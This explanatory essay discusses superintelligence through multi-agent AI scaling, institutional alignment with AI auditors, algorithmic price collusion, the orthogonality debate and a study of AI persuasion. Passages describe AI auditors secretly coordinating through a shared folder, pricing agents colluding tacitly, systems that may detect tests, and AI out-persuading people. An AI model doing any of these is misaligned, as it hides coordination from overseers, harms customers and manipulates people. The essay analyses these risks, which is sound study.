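Even if the factor is real, it only compares groups with other groups. It can't show that a group is superintelligent, or even that it does better than its best member would alone. A team of four could rank first out of 50 teams and still do no better than its strongest member would have done without the other three.

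### One AI agent or several

Researchers can run a fairer comparison with AI, since they can give one agent the same resources as a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They kept the instructions, tools and total computation the same and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

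- independent agents, whose separate results the system combines
- a centralised team, in which one agent assigns and checks the work
- a decentralised team, whose members exchange messages directly
- a hybrid of the last two

The results depended mainly on the task.

| Task | Team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
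| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent solved 40% of a set of problems, an 80.8% gain would raise that to 72%, and a 70% loss would lower it to 12%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the sales figures while another reads the debts. The planning task is harder to divide, because each step depends on earlier ones. Agents also have to compress what they know into messages, which use up part of the budget and leave out details. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked their work.

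Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams became less useful as the underlying models improved. It is unclear how far this will continue, since people also give better models harder work. The 45% mark may depend on the choice of benchmarks, because adding easy questions to a test raises every score without changing the value of teamwork.

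The statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases. This makes it much more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting how well that arrangement will work.

Adding agents can also take more computation than their contribution is worth. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents on building applications and found that the amount of text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. But a team can process less text per agent and still process more per application. Eight agents that each use 50,000 tokens use 400,000 in total, twice as many as one agent that uses 200,000.

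*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends measuring performance relative to resources and asking what one more agent adds. The fairest basic test compares a group with its best member at equal cost. Suppose one agent scores 60 for $10 and a team of five scores 70 for $50. The team scores ten points higher, but it is worse than the single agent if that agent could score 72 by spending $50 on more attempts and checking them.

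The 2025 study also cites evidence that debates between models don't reliably beat self-consistency, in which one model answers a question several times and its most common answer is used. Any test of debate therefore needs self-consistency as a control, or researchers could mistake the benefit of extra attempts for the benefit of discussion.

Comparing a group with a single agent given equal resources is a good test of efficiency, but it can miss what groups are best at. One person can't do 10,000 working lifetimes of work on an aircraft design, and an AI agent can keep only a limited amount of information in view. To find out whether a group can solve problems that a single agent can't, researchers should give the best single agent as much time and computation as it can use, then compare it with a team that has more resources. Passing either test wouldn't establish superintelligence unless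 the group also beat the best human groups in virtually every domain. Teams of a few agents working on office and programming tasks are very far from that standard.

### Institutional alignment

Calling corporations superintelligent can support opposite conclusions about AI. Miles describes people who conclude that corporations need much stricter control, and others who conclude that superintelligence must be fairly harmless because corporations have been. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a Slate Star Codex response to an essay by Ted Chiang, Alexander accepts that a corporation and a future AI could both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. But sharing that danger doesn't mean they have similar abilities, since evolution also optimises without being an intellect.

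Many of the restraints on corporations come from their human members. Arbital points out that directors can go to prison, employees may refuse to harm themselves and their families, and other companies and governments are about as fast and clever as the corporation. Miles adds that corporations react slowly enough for governments to keep up. A corporation made of AI agents could lose most of these restraints while keeping its legal form.

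Evans and colleagues propose replacing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training AI to behave well, with "institutional alignment". In the usual method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and think it can't scale to billions of agents. Human societies rely instead on institutions such as courts and markets, whose roles and rules keep working when the people in them change. Under the proposal, AI agents and people would fill similar roles, and some agents would check others. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine a government agency's risk assessments.

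One advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't require every agent to be trustworthy. If two independent auditors each miss 10% of violations, only 1% will get past both. But if the auditors are copies of one model, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second adds nothing. The company's hiring program could be another copy with the same blind spot. So institutional alignment requires agents that differ in training, information and incentives as well as in job title.

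Evans and colleagues also say that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fulfil its role. This is only partly true of human courts, which bar judges with a stake in the case and punish those who take bribes. The threat of prison deters people because they care about their freedom. A digital judge may need some other reason not to favour one side, and giving it one again requires training individual agents well. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* similarly warns that the analogy between human groups and AI is limited because physical barriers such as fences control people more reliably than they control software.

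Checks also need a rough balance of power. If one system could outwit all the auditors together, adding more auditors of the same kind might not help. Institutions with human members can also fail even when everyone follows the rules, if the rules don't cover the harm. A hiring program could pass every legal test for discrimination and still reject thousands of good applicants for no reason.

Agents might also work together when their roles are supposed to keep them apart. For example, two auditors told to work alone could agree on a verdict by leaving each other notes in a shared folder. To prevent this, an institution would have to control the channels between agents and look for unauthorised messages. Safety tests that run one agent at a time would miss anything that only a group can do.

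## Performing well among others who respond

An AI system that works among people, companies and other AI systems can change how they behave, and their new behaviour can make what the system learned out of date. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI research ignores this. They use "solipsistic superintelligence" to mean an extremely capable problem solver built as if nobody would react to it. They criticise how researchers build and score systems, setting aside definitions based on capability thresholds and offering no rival definition of superintelligence.

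### The back road

Suppose 100 drivers cross a town every morning. A back road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every five cars on it, and the main road always takes 20. Only 20 drivers know about the back road, so it takes them 14 minutes. Accurate records show that the back road is six minutes faster, so a navigation system sends all 100 drivers there, and the trip then takes 30 minutes.

The system's design relied on all three assumptions that Trivedi and colleagues criticise. The first was that the world is independent of the system's actions, so its advice couldn't affect the traffic. The second was that the data would look the same after release as before. The third was that the system was the only actor, so other drivers were treated as part of the environment rather than as people choosing a route.

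These assumptions fit a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent making a series of decisions. The agent observes the current state and picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state and reward. In a Markov game, several agents act, and the next state and everyone's rewards depend on all their actions. One agent's best action then depends on what the others do, so researchers look for an equilibrium. This is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In the example, 50 drivers on each road is an equilibrium, because both roads then take 20 minutes.

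Trivedi and colleagues say a problem has endogenous non-stationarity when releasing a system leads others to respond in ways that change how the state evolves or what rewards the system gets. A snowstorm also changes travel times, but it doesn't count, because the system didn't cause it. The resulting loss is the train-test-deploy gap:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Here π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. J_train is the policy's expected total reward on historical data, and J_deploy is its expected total reward after release. If the reward is minus the travel time, the gap in the example is −14 − (−30), or 16 minutes.

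Optimisation is called self-undermining when a change that improves the result on old data makes the real result worse. In the traffic example, this happens once more than 25 drivers take the back road.

| Drivers on the back road | Average trip predicted from old records | Actual average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.8 min | 18.8 min |
| 25 | 18.5 min | 18.75 min |
| 50 | 17 min | 20 min |
| 100 | 14 min | 30 min |

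Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimisation undermines itself under certain conditions, one of which is that other people's responses harm the system's results. But responses can also improve the results. If an app recommends a bus route and the bus company responds by running more buses, the advice turns out better than expected from the app's records. Whether the gap between expected and actual results is harmful therefore depends on who responds and what they want.

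### Cooperation as a choice between equilibria

Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" in an unusual sense, for the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Suppose people at a bus stop can either queue or push. When queueing is the habit, people send anyone who pushes to the back, and when pushing is the habit, anyone who waits politely never gets on. Both habits sustain themselves, but pushing is worse, especially for frail passengers. Cooperation is how people come to queue, and how they return to queueing if the habit breaks down.

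In this sense, cooperation can include competition. Shops that undercut one another help a society reach low prices, while shops that collude to keep prices high hinder it.

Cooperation is then a property of a society, not of any one system, so the paper's title must mean that a solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to help society reach good equilibria. That claim is partly true by definition, because in the limiting case that Trivedi and colleagues describe, the system can anticipate everything except how the world responds to its release. Whether scaling up today's methods would produce such a system is an empirical question.

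A powerful system could tip a society into a worse equilibrium that is hard to leave. Trivedi and colleagues measure this risk as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one. Someone has to decide how to add up welfare, and people with different values may disagree.

### Would better prediction solve it?

A system that predicts how others will respond can solve the back-road problem. If it knew how traffic affects travel time, it would send only 25 drivers down that road, which gives the lowest possible average travel time. Trivedi and colleagues argue that prediction can't solve the problem in general, because of novelty, reflexivity, the number of joint states and legitimacy.

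The argument from novelty is that no historical data describe a world in which the new system is already in use. But a good theory can predict situations that nobody has seen, just as the formula gives 30 minutes for 100 cars even if there have never been more than 20. A company can also release a system gradually and watch what happens, although this may fail if behaviour changes suddenly. For example, a few people pushing at the bus stop might make no difference until everyone else gives up on the queue.

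Reflexivity means that people respond to the prediction itself. If the system predicts that the back road will take 14 minutes, everyone chooses it and the drive takes 30. If it predicts 30, nobody chooses the back road, and the drive would have taken 10. But if it predicts 20, drivers have no reason to prefer either road, and the forecast is right if half of them choose each. So a forecast can sometimes account for its own effect.

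This is harder when others benefit from being unpredictable. If a footballer picks a side at random for each penalty, no goalkeeper, however intelligent, can expect to guess correctly more than half the time. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where traders remove patterns by profiting from them. They add that when two systems predict each other, each has to model the other's model of itself, and so on without end. Any real system must stop somewhere and treat the other as fixed. Solving for an equilibrium directly can avoid this regress, but if there are several equilibria, the system still has to work out which one the others expect.

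The number of joint states also grows very quickly. With two roads, 100 drivers can make about 10³⁰ combinations of choices, but the travel time depends only on how many take the back road, which leaves 101 cases. Trivedi and colleagues say that researchers usually simplify such problems by treating the other agents as fixed, which repeats the original mistake. Counting drivers avoids that mistake, but it works only when it doesn't matter who does what, so it can't simplify a peace negotiation between six governments.

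These three difficulties limit people as well as machines. They show that a superintelligence could not predict everything, but not that it would predict worse than people. Bostrom's definition requires only that it greatly exceed people. It could make many mistakes and still exceed them greatly, except in contests like the penalty, where chance leaves little room for skill.

Legitimacy is a separate objection, which would apply even if the system predicted perfectly. The best plan for the town gives 75 drivers a trip that takes five minutes longer than the other 25 drivers' trip. If those 75 drivers find out and start choosing their own routes, the average trip goes back to 20 minutes. A rota that gives each driver the back road one day in four might last if drivers consider it fair enough to follow.

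A capable system might predict which plans people would accept, so this part of the objection is partly about prediction too. But Trivedi and colleagues also say that people should be able to contest a decision, contribute what they know and demand reasons, even when the decision is correct. This claim is about how an open society should make decisions, not what a system can do. It doesn't require everyone to take part in every decision. For example, residents can elect a council that lets engineers set the timing of traffic lights, as long as the residents can complain and vote the council out.

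### One system or many

Some people think a single well-aligned system, one that reliably pursues aims people would endorse, would be safer than many interacting ones. Trivedi and colleagues discuss this objection, citing Bostrom's 2014 book. Multiple systems can race, collude or reach deadlock, and they may be harder for people to oversee. The traffic example gives the objection some support. One navigation system serving everyone could achieve an average time of 18.75 minutes. The average would be about 18.9 minutes if two companies each minimised the total time of their own 50 customers, and 20 minutes if every driver chose alone.

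Trivedi and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison, because even a single system would have to operate among people, institutions and other software. It would also be a single point of failure. When one system misjudged the back road, all 100 drivers were late. If five companies had served 20 drivers each and only one had made the mistake, at most 40 cars would have been on the road, and the trip would have taken no more than 18 minutes. Splitting the drivers up would help much less if all five companies had learned from the same records.

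The rebuttal is a good reason to design systems that account for others' responses, but a weaker reason to have many systems, because a single system can be designed that way too.

### What the Legg-Hutter score leaves out

Genewein and colleagues reply that the Legg-Hutter score already covers this, because its environments include changing ones and cooperative tasks. A partner who returns favours and punishes cheating counts as one such environment. In principle, maximising the score would therefore not produce a solipsistic superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably need more careful training and evaluation than today's practice of scoring systems on many mostly static tasks. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers, so the two groups probably don't disagree very much.

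The reply is right about which environments the score includes, but the score gives complicated ones very little weight. If describing an environment with a skilled negotiator takes 100 more bits than describing a simple one, the negotiator's environment gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. Two agents could therefore get almost the same score even if one negotiated far better than the other.

Practical tests built on related principles gave a similar result. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report that people usually scored about the same as fairly simple programs. This may be because the tests contained few other agents, and those were too simple to produce much social behaviour.

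The score also counts only the agent's own reward. If two sellers keep prices high instead of competing, both earn more and score higher, while their customers lose. An agent with a very high score would work well with others or exploit them, depending on which earned it more reward. Cooperation in Trivedi and colleagues' sense also depends on how the customers fare.

Even AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, can't allow for the possibility that it is dealing with another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for other universal agents.

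Both groups agree that today's tests are too static, but they disagree about whether a more capable system, trained on a wide enough range of tasks, would also be better at reaching good joint outcomes. Neither paper reports an experiment that could settle the question.

### Tests that adapt

Besides better institutions, Trivedi and colleagues call for dynamic evaluation, in which the other participants in a test learn from the system's behaviour and change their own. The score then measures the system together with the population it has influenced.

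A repeated game shows why this matters. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One system always defects. The other plays tit for tat, which means that it cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. Their scores after 100 rounds depend on the partner:

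| Partner | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 |
| Plays tit for tat | 300 | 104 |
| Always defects | 99 | 100 |
| Cooperates for ten rounds, then plays tit for tat | 300 | 140 |

The last partner is a very simple learner. The defector finishes far ahead in a static test with trusting partners, but falls far behind if those partners learn after ten rounds.

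The table also shows that the ranking depends on the partners, which makes scores hard to compare across populations. In a dynamic test, two systems may start with the same partners but soon face different behavior, because each population adapts to the system it meets. A system could even raise its score by making its partners timid. Evaluators can start every system with the same partners and learning rules, repeat the test with several populations, and also report how the partners did.

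Trivedi and colleagues add that the partners must adapt strategically, not at random, and that evaluators must state how deeply the partners model the system and what kind of equilibrium the test is meant to measure. They say no current method meets all their requirements. Simulated societies can run quickly but may not respond as real people would. Tests with people who return for several sessions are more realistic but can still miss slow changes. For example, radiologists who rely on an AI might gradually get worse at finding tumours without it, and a month-long test would probably miss this.

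Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss a proposal that comes closer to a definition, treating social intelligence as the ability to perform well in many environments with many different agents. This is circular, because a test's difficulty depends on how intelligent the other agents are, which someone would have to measure first. The proposed solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, starts with random programs, most of them very simple. They interact, and those that earn little reward are more likely to be replaced, so each generation should make the test harder than the last.

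On such an account, a superintelligence might be an agent that does far better than people would among partners and rivals more capable than any person. But its success would depend on the habits of those partners and rivals as well as their ability. If the programs evolved to cheat one another, an agent that does well among them might do badly among people who keep their promises.

### Pricing programs

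Systems that each behave acceptably can produce a bad outcome together. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs them £5. Each day, 100 customers buy the lamp from the cheaper shop, if the price is £10 or less. If both shops charge £10, each sells 50 lamps and makes £250. A shop that cuts its price to £9.99 makes £499 that day, but the other shop may respond, and the price could fall almost to £5. A pricing program that learns this may keep the price at £10. It has done what its owner wanted and made no agreement with anyone, but customers pay about twice the competitive price.

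*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that pricing programs in simulated markets consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. When one cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while and then gradually raised them again.

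There is also evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Assad's earlier working paper estimates that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

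A safety trial at one station would therefore have found no harm. The evidence is indirect because adoption is inferred, but the pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits improved demand forecasting, which should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents based on language models can also keep prices high without being told to collude. But algorithms don't always keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first tested seven standard learning algorithms in a simulated market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had reached competitive prices.

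The results for language models depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that saw the raw history of their rival's prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against each other. Agents that saw a summary and only occasionally updated a probability distribution over prices moved towards competitive prices. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two kinds, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could miss these differences.

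Keeping prices high also requires patience. Suppose a shop values £1 tomorrow at £δ today. Charging £10 for ever is worth £250/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth about £500 if the price then falls to cost for good. Keeping the price high is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at least about 0.5. With ten shops, each would make only £50 a day at the high price, and δ would have to be at least about 0.9.

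*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient one has more to gain from undercutting. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies cover only two sellers, although theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more. The German result may therefore not apply to a website with hundreds of sellers. But if many of them used the same model with similar settings, their agents might be equally patient, which would remove one obstacle to collusion.

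A regulator could learn more by testing pricing agents together and measuring what customers pay. But even seven types of agent can form 28 pairs and 84 groups of three if types can repeat. Each group might also behave differently if its members saw different information.

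## Whether a definition can make superintelligence safe

A pricing program can learn how customers respond to it without caring what they pay. Some philosophers think that a deep enough understanding of others would make such indifference impossible. If superintelligence requires that kind of understanding, every superintelligence would be benevolent. The argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence fully understands every other being's point of view.
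2. Anyone who fully understands a being's suffering has a reason to prevent it.
3. A superintelligence acts on its reasons.
4. So a superintelligence tries to prevent suffering, which makes it benevolent.

Anyone can make premise 1 true by defining "superintelligence" that way. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to defend because "reason" has two meanings. It can mean something that counts in favor of an action, as a smoker has a reason to quit even if it never moves him to. In that sense premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 assumes that a superintelligence does whatever it ought to do. "Reason" can also mean something that actually moves an agent. Premise 3 is then easy to accept, but premise 2 becomes the claim that nobody can understand suffering and remain unmoved, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

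Reasons can also be outweighed. A dentist has a reason not to hurt a patient but a stronger reason to pull the tooth. The conclusion that a superintelligent system would be safe follows only if its reason to prevent suffering outweighs the system's other goals.

### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) gives the fullest version of this argument. An extract published by Qualia Computing lists what a "full-spectrum superintelligence" needs: a unified experience of the world, a self, the ability to take others' perspectives, a way to tell the important from the trivial, the ability to reason in many states of consciousness, and the rule-following ability that IQ tests measure. Pearce thinks faster computers will clearly improve rule-following, but is much less sure they will improve the other abilities.

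In another extract, *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), Pearce considers the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He replies that understanding comes in degrees, and that knowing someone is in pain differs from representing what the pain is like. He compares full understanding to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. A superintelligence with a far more powerful version would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it couldn't wantonly hurt anyone. By this standard, ordinary people's indifference to strangers is partly an intellectual failure.

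This supports premise 2 by making feeling part of understanding. In a comment on the extract, G Gordon Worley III objects that it assumes a superintelligence would model others as people do, by reusing the machinery it uses to model itself. A machine might instead learn to predict from a million medical records when a patient will cry out, without feeling anything. Pearce could say that the machine doesn't fully understand the patient, but it might still understand enough to hurt her effectively.

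A machine that shares someone's pain won't necessarily help them either. People who can't bear to watch an operation leave the room, and the machine might similarly switch off the sense that was causing it distress. It might also kill everyone painlessly in their sleep, which would end their suffering and its own. And if it took on every perspective, it would feel a torturer's pleasure as well as the victim's pain, so it would need a standard for deciding which matters more. Pearce's list includes one, but he admits that what matters is "hugely contentious". Much of the machine's benevolence would therefore depend on that standard rather than on its ability to take perspectives.

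Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't show that people are safe. Pearce says that benevolence towards all sentient beings need not mean friendliness towards humans in particular. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating humans in our present form, and suggests that it might turn a person's matter into a "blissful smart angel". Many people would consider that a catastrophe, especially if it happened without their consent.

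Pearce's argument also doesn't cover the systems that companies are building. In his slides *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, he classes large language models as "zombie" intelligence, meaning they have no experience. He defines artificial superintelligence in the usual way, as software that radically surpasses all humans in most or all intellectual tasks. Software could meet that definition without being full-spectrum, and his argument gives no reason to expect such software to be kind.

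### Petersen's learned goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without including benevolence in the definition. He starts with Bostrom's imaginary machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Even this goal is vague, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, or whether a clip counts if nobody is left to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen argues that the machine must learn what its goal is.

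It is unclear how a machine could learn a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. It needs a standard for choosing between goals, but then that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning that the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal itself, but it can rule goals out. For example, a machine can't coherently aim both to make clips under 20 nanometres and to avoid making them.

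Petersen then argues that coherence has to extend over time. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent planner would avoid this conflict by treating its later self's goals as continuous with its own.

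Software that can copy and divide itself has no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. Petersen applies the same idea in reverse, arguing that the machine should see its designers' goals as continuous with its own, and their goals as continuous with other people's. It would then try to make everyone's goals fit together, which he thinks is what ethical reasoning is.

The step from the machine's own future to its designers' past is the hardest to accept. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but they can use contraception without being incoherent. A machine could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips and still prefer its own version of the goal. It could also make its goals coherent by ignoring everyone else's. Petersen acknowledges a similar objection to earlier theories, that a perfectly coherent Caligula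 could try to maximise suffering.

He gives the argument about a 30% chance of being right. It combines five ideas he attributes to Bostrom with one of his own about designers. If these six steps were independent, each would need to be about 82% likely for the whole argument to reach 30%. He does not treat the other 70% as the chance of disaster, since people might deliberately build an ethical superintelligence even if the argument is wrong. But he allows that if programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have no goal left to learn, and the argument would offer no protection.

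### The orthogonality thesis

The main opposing view is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On this view, an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

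Bostrom uses "intelligence" here to mean instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less" to allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis can hold even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them. Bostrom says an agent could still be a superb planner while lacking a faculty needed for that understanding. Pearce could agree and call such an agent a zombie. To that extent, he and Bostrom disagree more about which abilities deserve the name "intelligence" than about what a machine could do.

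The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. That is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence must be benevolent, since a single possible exception would disprove it, but it doesn't show that a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI when they move from saying it is possible to saying it is likely. Bostrom's paper also notes that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, such as respecting people.

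Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and that current AI research gives further reasons to think so. But in an informal summary, Dung also presents some evidence for a link between intelligence and morality, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Exceptions included the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. The Nazis also persecuted many leading scientists, who had an obvious reason to oppose them regardless of intelligence. Even a strong link in people might not extend to machines, which needn't share our emotions or upbringing.

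### Two meanings of intelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers performance in virtually all domains, but in his orthogonality thesis, intelligence refers to planning and choosing means to goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this difference undermines the standard case that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. As they reconstruct it, that case has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

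"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" examines the argument that AI threatens human survival. One premise is that humans may lose control of a superintelligent AI, and the other, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The paper accepts both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal a system already has. The argument would then be invalid, because its conclusion follows only if "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises.

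Müller and Cannon try using a single meaning of intelligence throughout. If it means general intelligence, they see no reason why a system that greatly exceeds people couldn't reflect on its goals and improve them, as people do. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would threaten humanity. A program that plays Go deals only with the game. To become an existential risk, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can realise such things couldn't also realise that some goals are better than others.

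They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to an army's general who may abandon a battle to win the war. But the general has only changed her means, since her final goal is still to win the war. A general who asked whether the war was just would be a better example, but it is less obvious that skill at winning wars leads anyone to ask that question.

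In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A machine can reflect on its goals without becoming ethical. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It has to compare the two goals by some standard, and its present standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. It might change if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it but offered 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching, though even then it would be acting to get more paperclips.

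Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility", all else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and greater intelligence should make the machine less likely to believe it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine could accept the claim without changing its behaviour, because its only goal is to win at Go.

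This reply could fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but admits that his own argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Dung thinks people who rely on the link between moral judgement and motivation misunderstand what it implies. The link may also be weak, since someone who sincerely believes eating meat is wrong may feel some reluctance and still eat it.

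Even Häggström's three conditions wouldn't guarantee human survival. If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized, a superintelligence might replace human brains with matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

Müller and Cannon are right that the meaning of "intelligence" can shift, but the risk argument doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis in its most general form. It requires only that a system far better than people in virtually every domain could have a goal that is disastrous for them. Ethics is one of those domains, but a system could excel at it by giving very good moral advice that it never follows. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) already allowed that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, but left it up to its designers to choose its original motivations.

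Müller and Cannon consider a similar repair, in which a system has moral insight but no moral motivation. They reply that this assumption needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The assumption does need a defence, but making the thesis unnecessary would not make the machine any safer.

### The skilled manipulator

A skilled manipulator is the hardest case for the view that understanding leads to benevolence. Suppose a man writes to a lonely widow every evening. He remembers her husband's birthday, notices when she is ashamed to ask for help, and knows which worry will make her send him £20,000.

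Pearce could say that a man who took £20,000 from a grieving woman doesn't fully understand her because he doesn't feel her grief. That may be true, but he didn't need to feel it to take her money. If he did feel it, he might decide that the money was worth a bad week, just as people run marathons despite the pain.

Predicting feelings, sharing them and acting to help can all come apart:

| Person | Predicts others' feelings | Shares them | Acts to help |
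|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulator | Yes | No | No |
| A relative who can't bear to visit the hospital | Yes | Yes | No |
| A calm surgeon | Yes | No | Yes |

All three would score high on a test of perspective-taking. Johnson and colleagues' account of wisdom also includes balancing conflicting interests, but a manipulator could describe a fair balance perfectly in a test and then ignore it. To find out whether a system cares, evaluators would have to see what it does when helping people requires a sacrifice and it doesn't expect anyone to check. Even then, they might find it hard to rule out that it suspected a test.

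### AI persuaders and human experts

AI systems can already influence people better than many human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

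The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a fundraising company and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
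|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They didn't become significantly more persuasive.

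In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These are large differences for short conversations, but the effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The persuaders were strangers communicating by text, so a trusted friend or a face-to-face conversation might do better.

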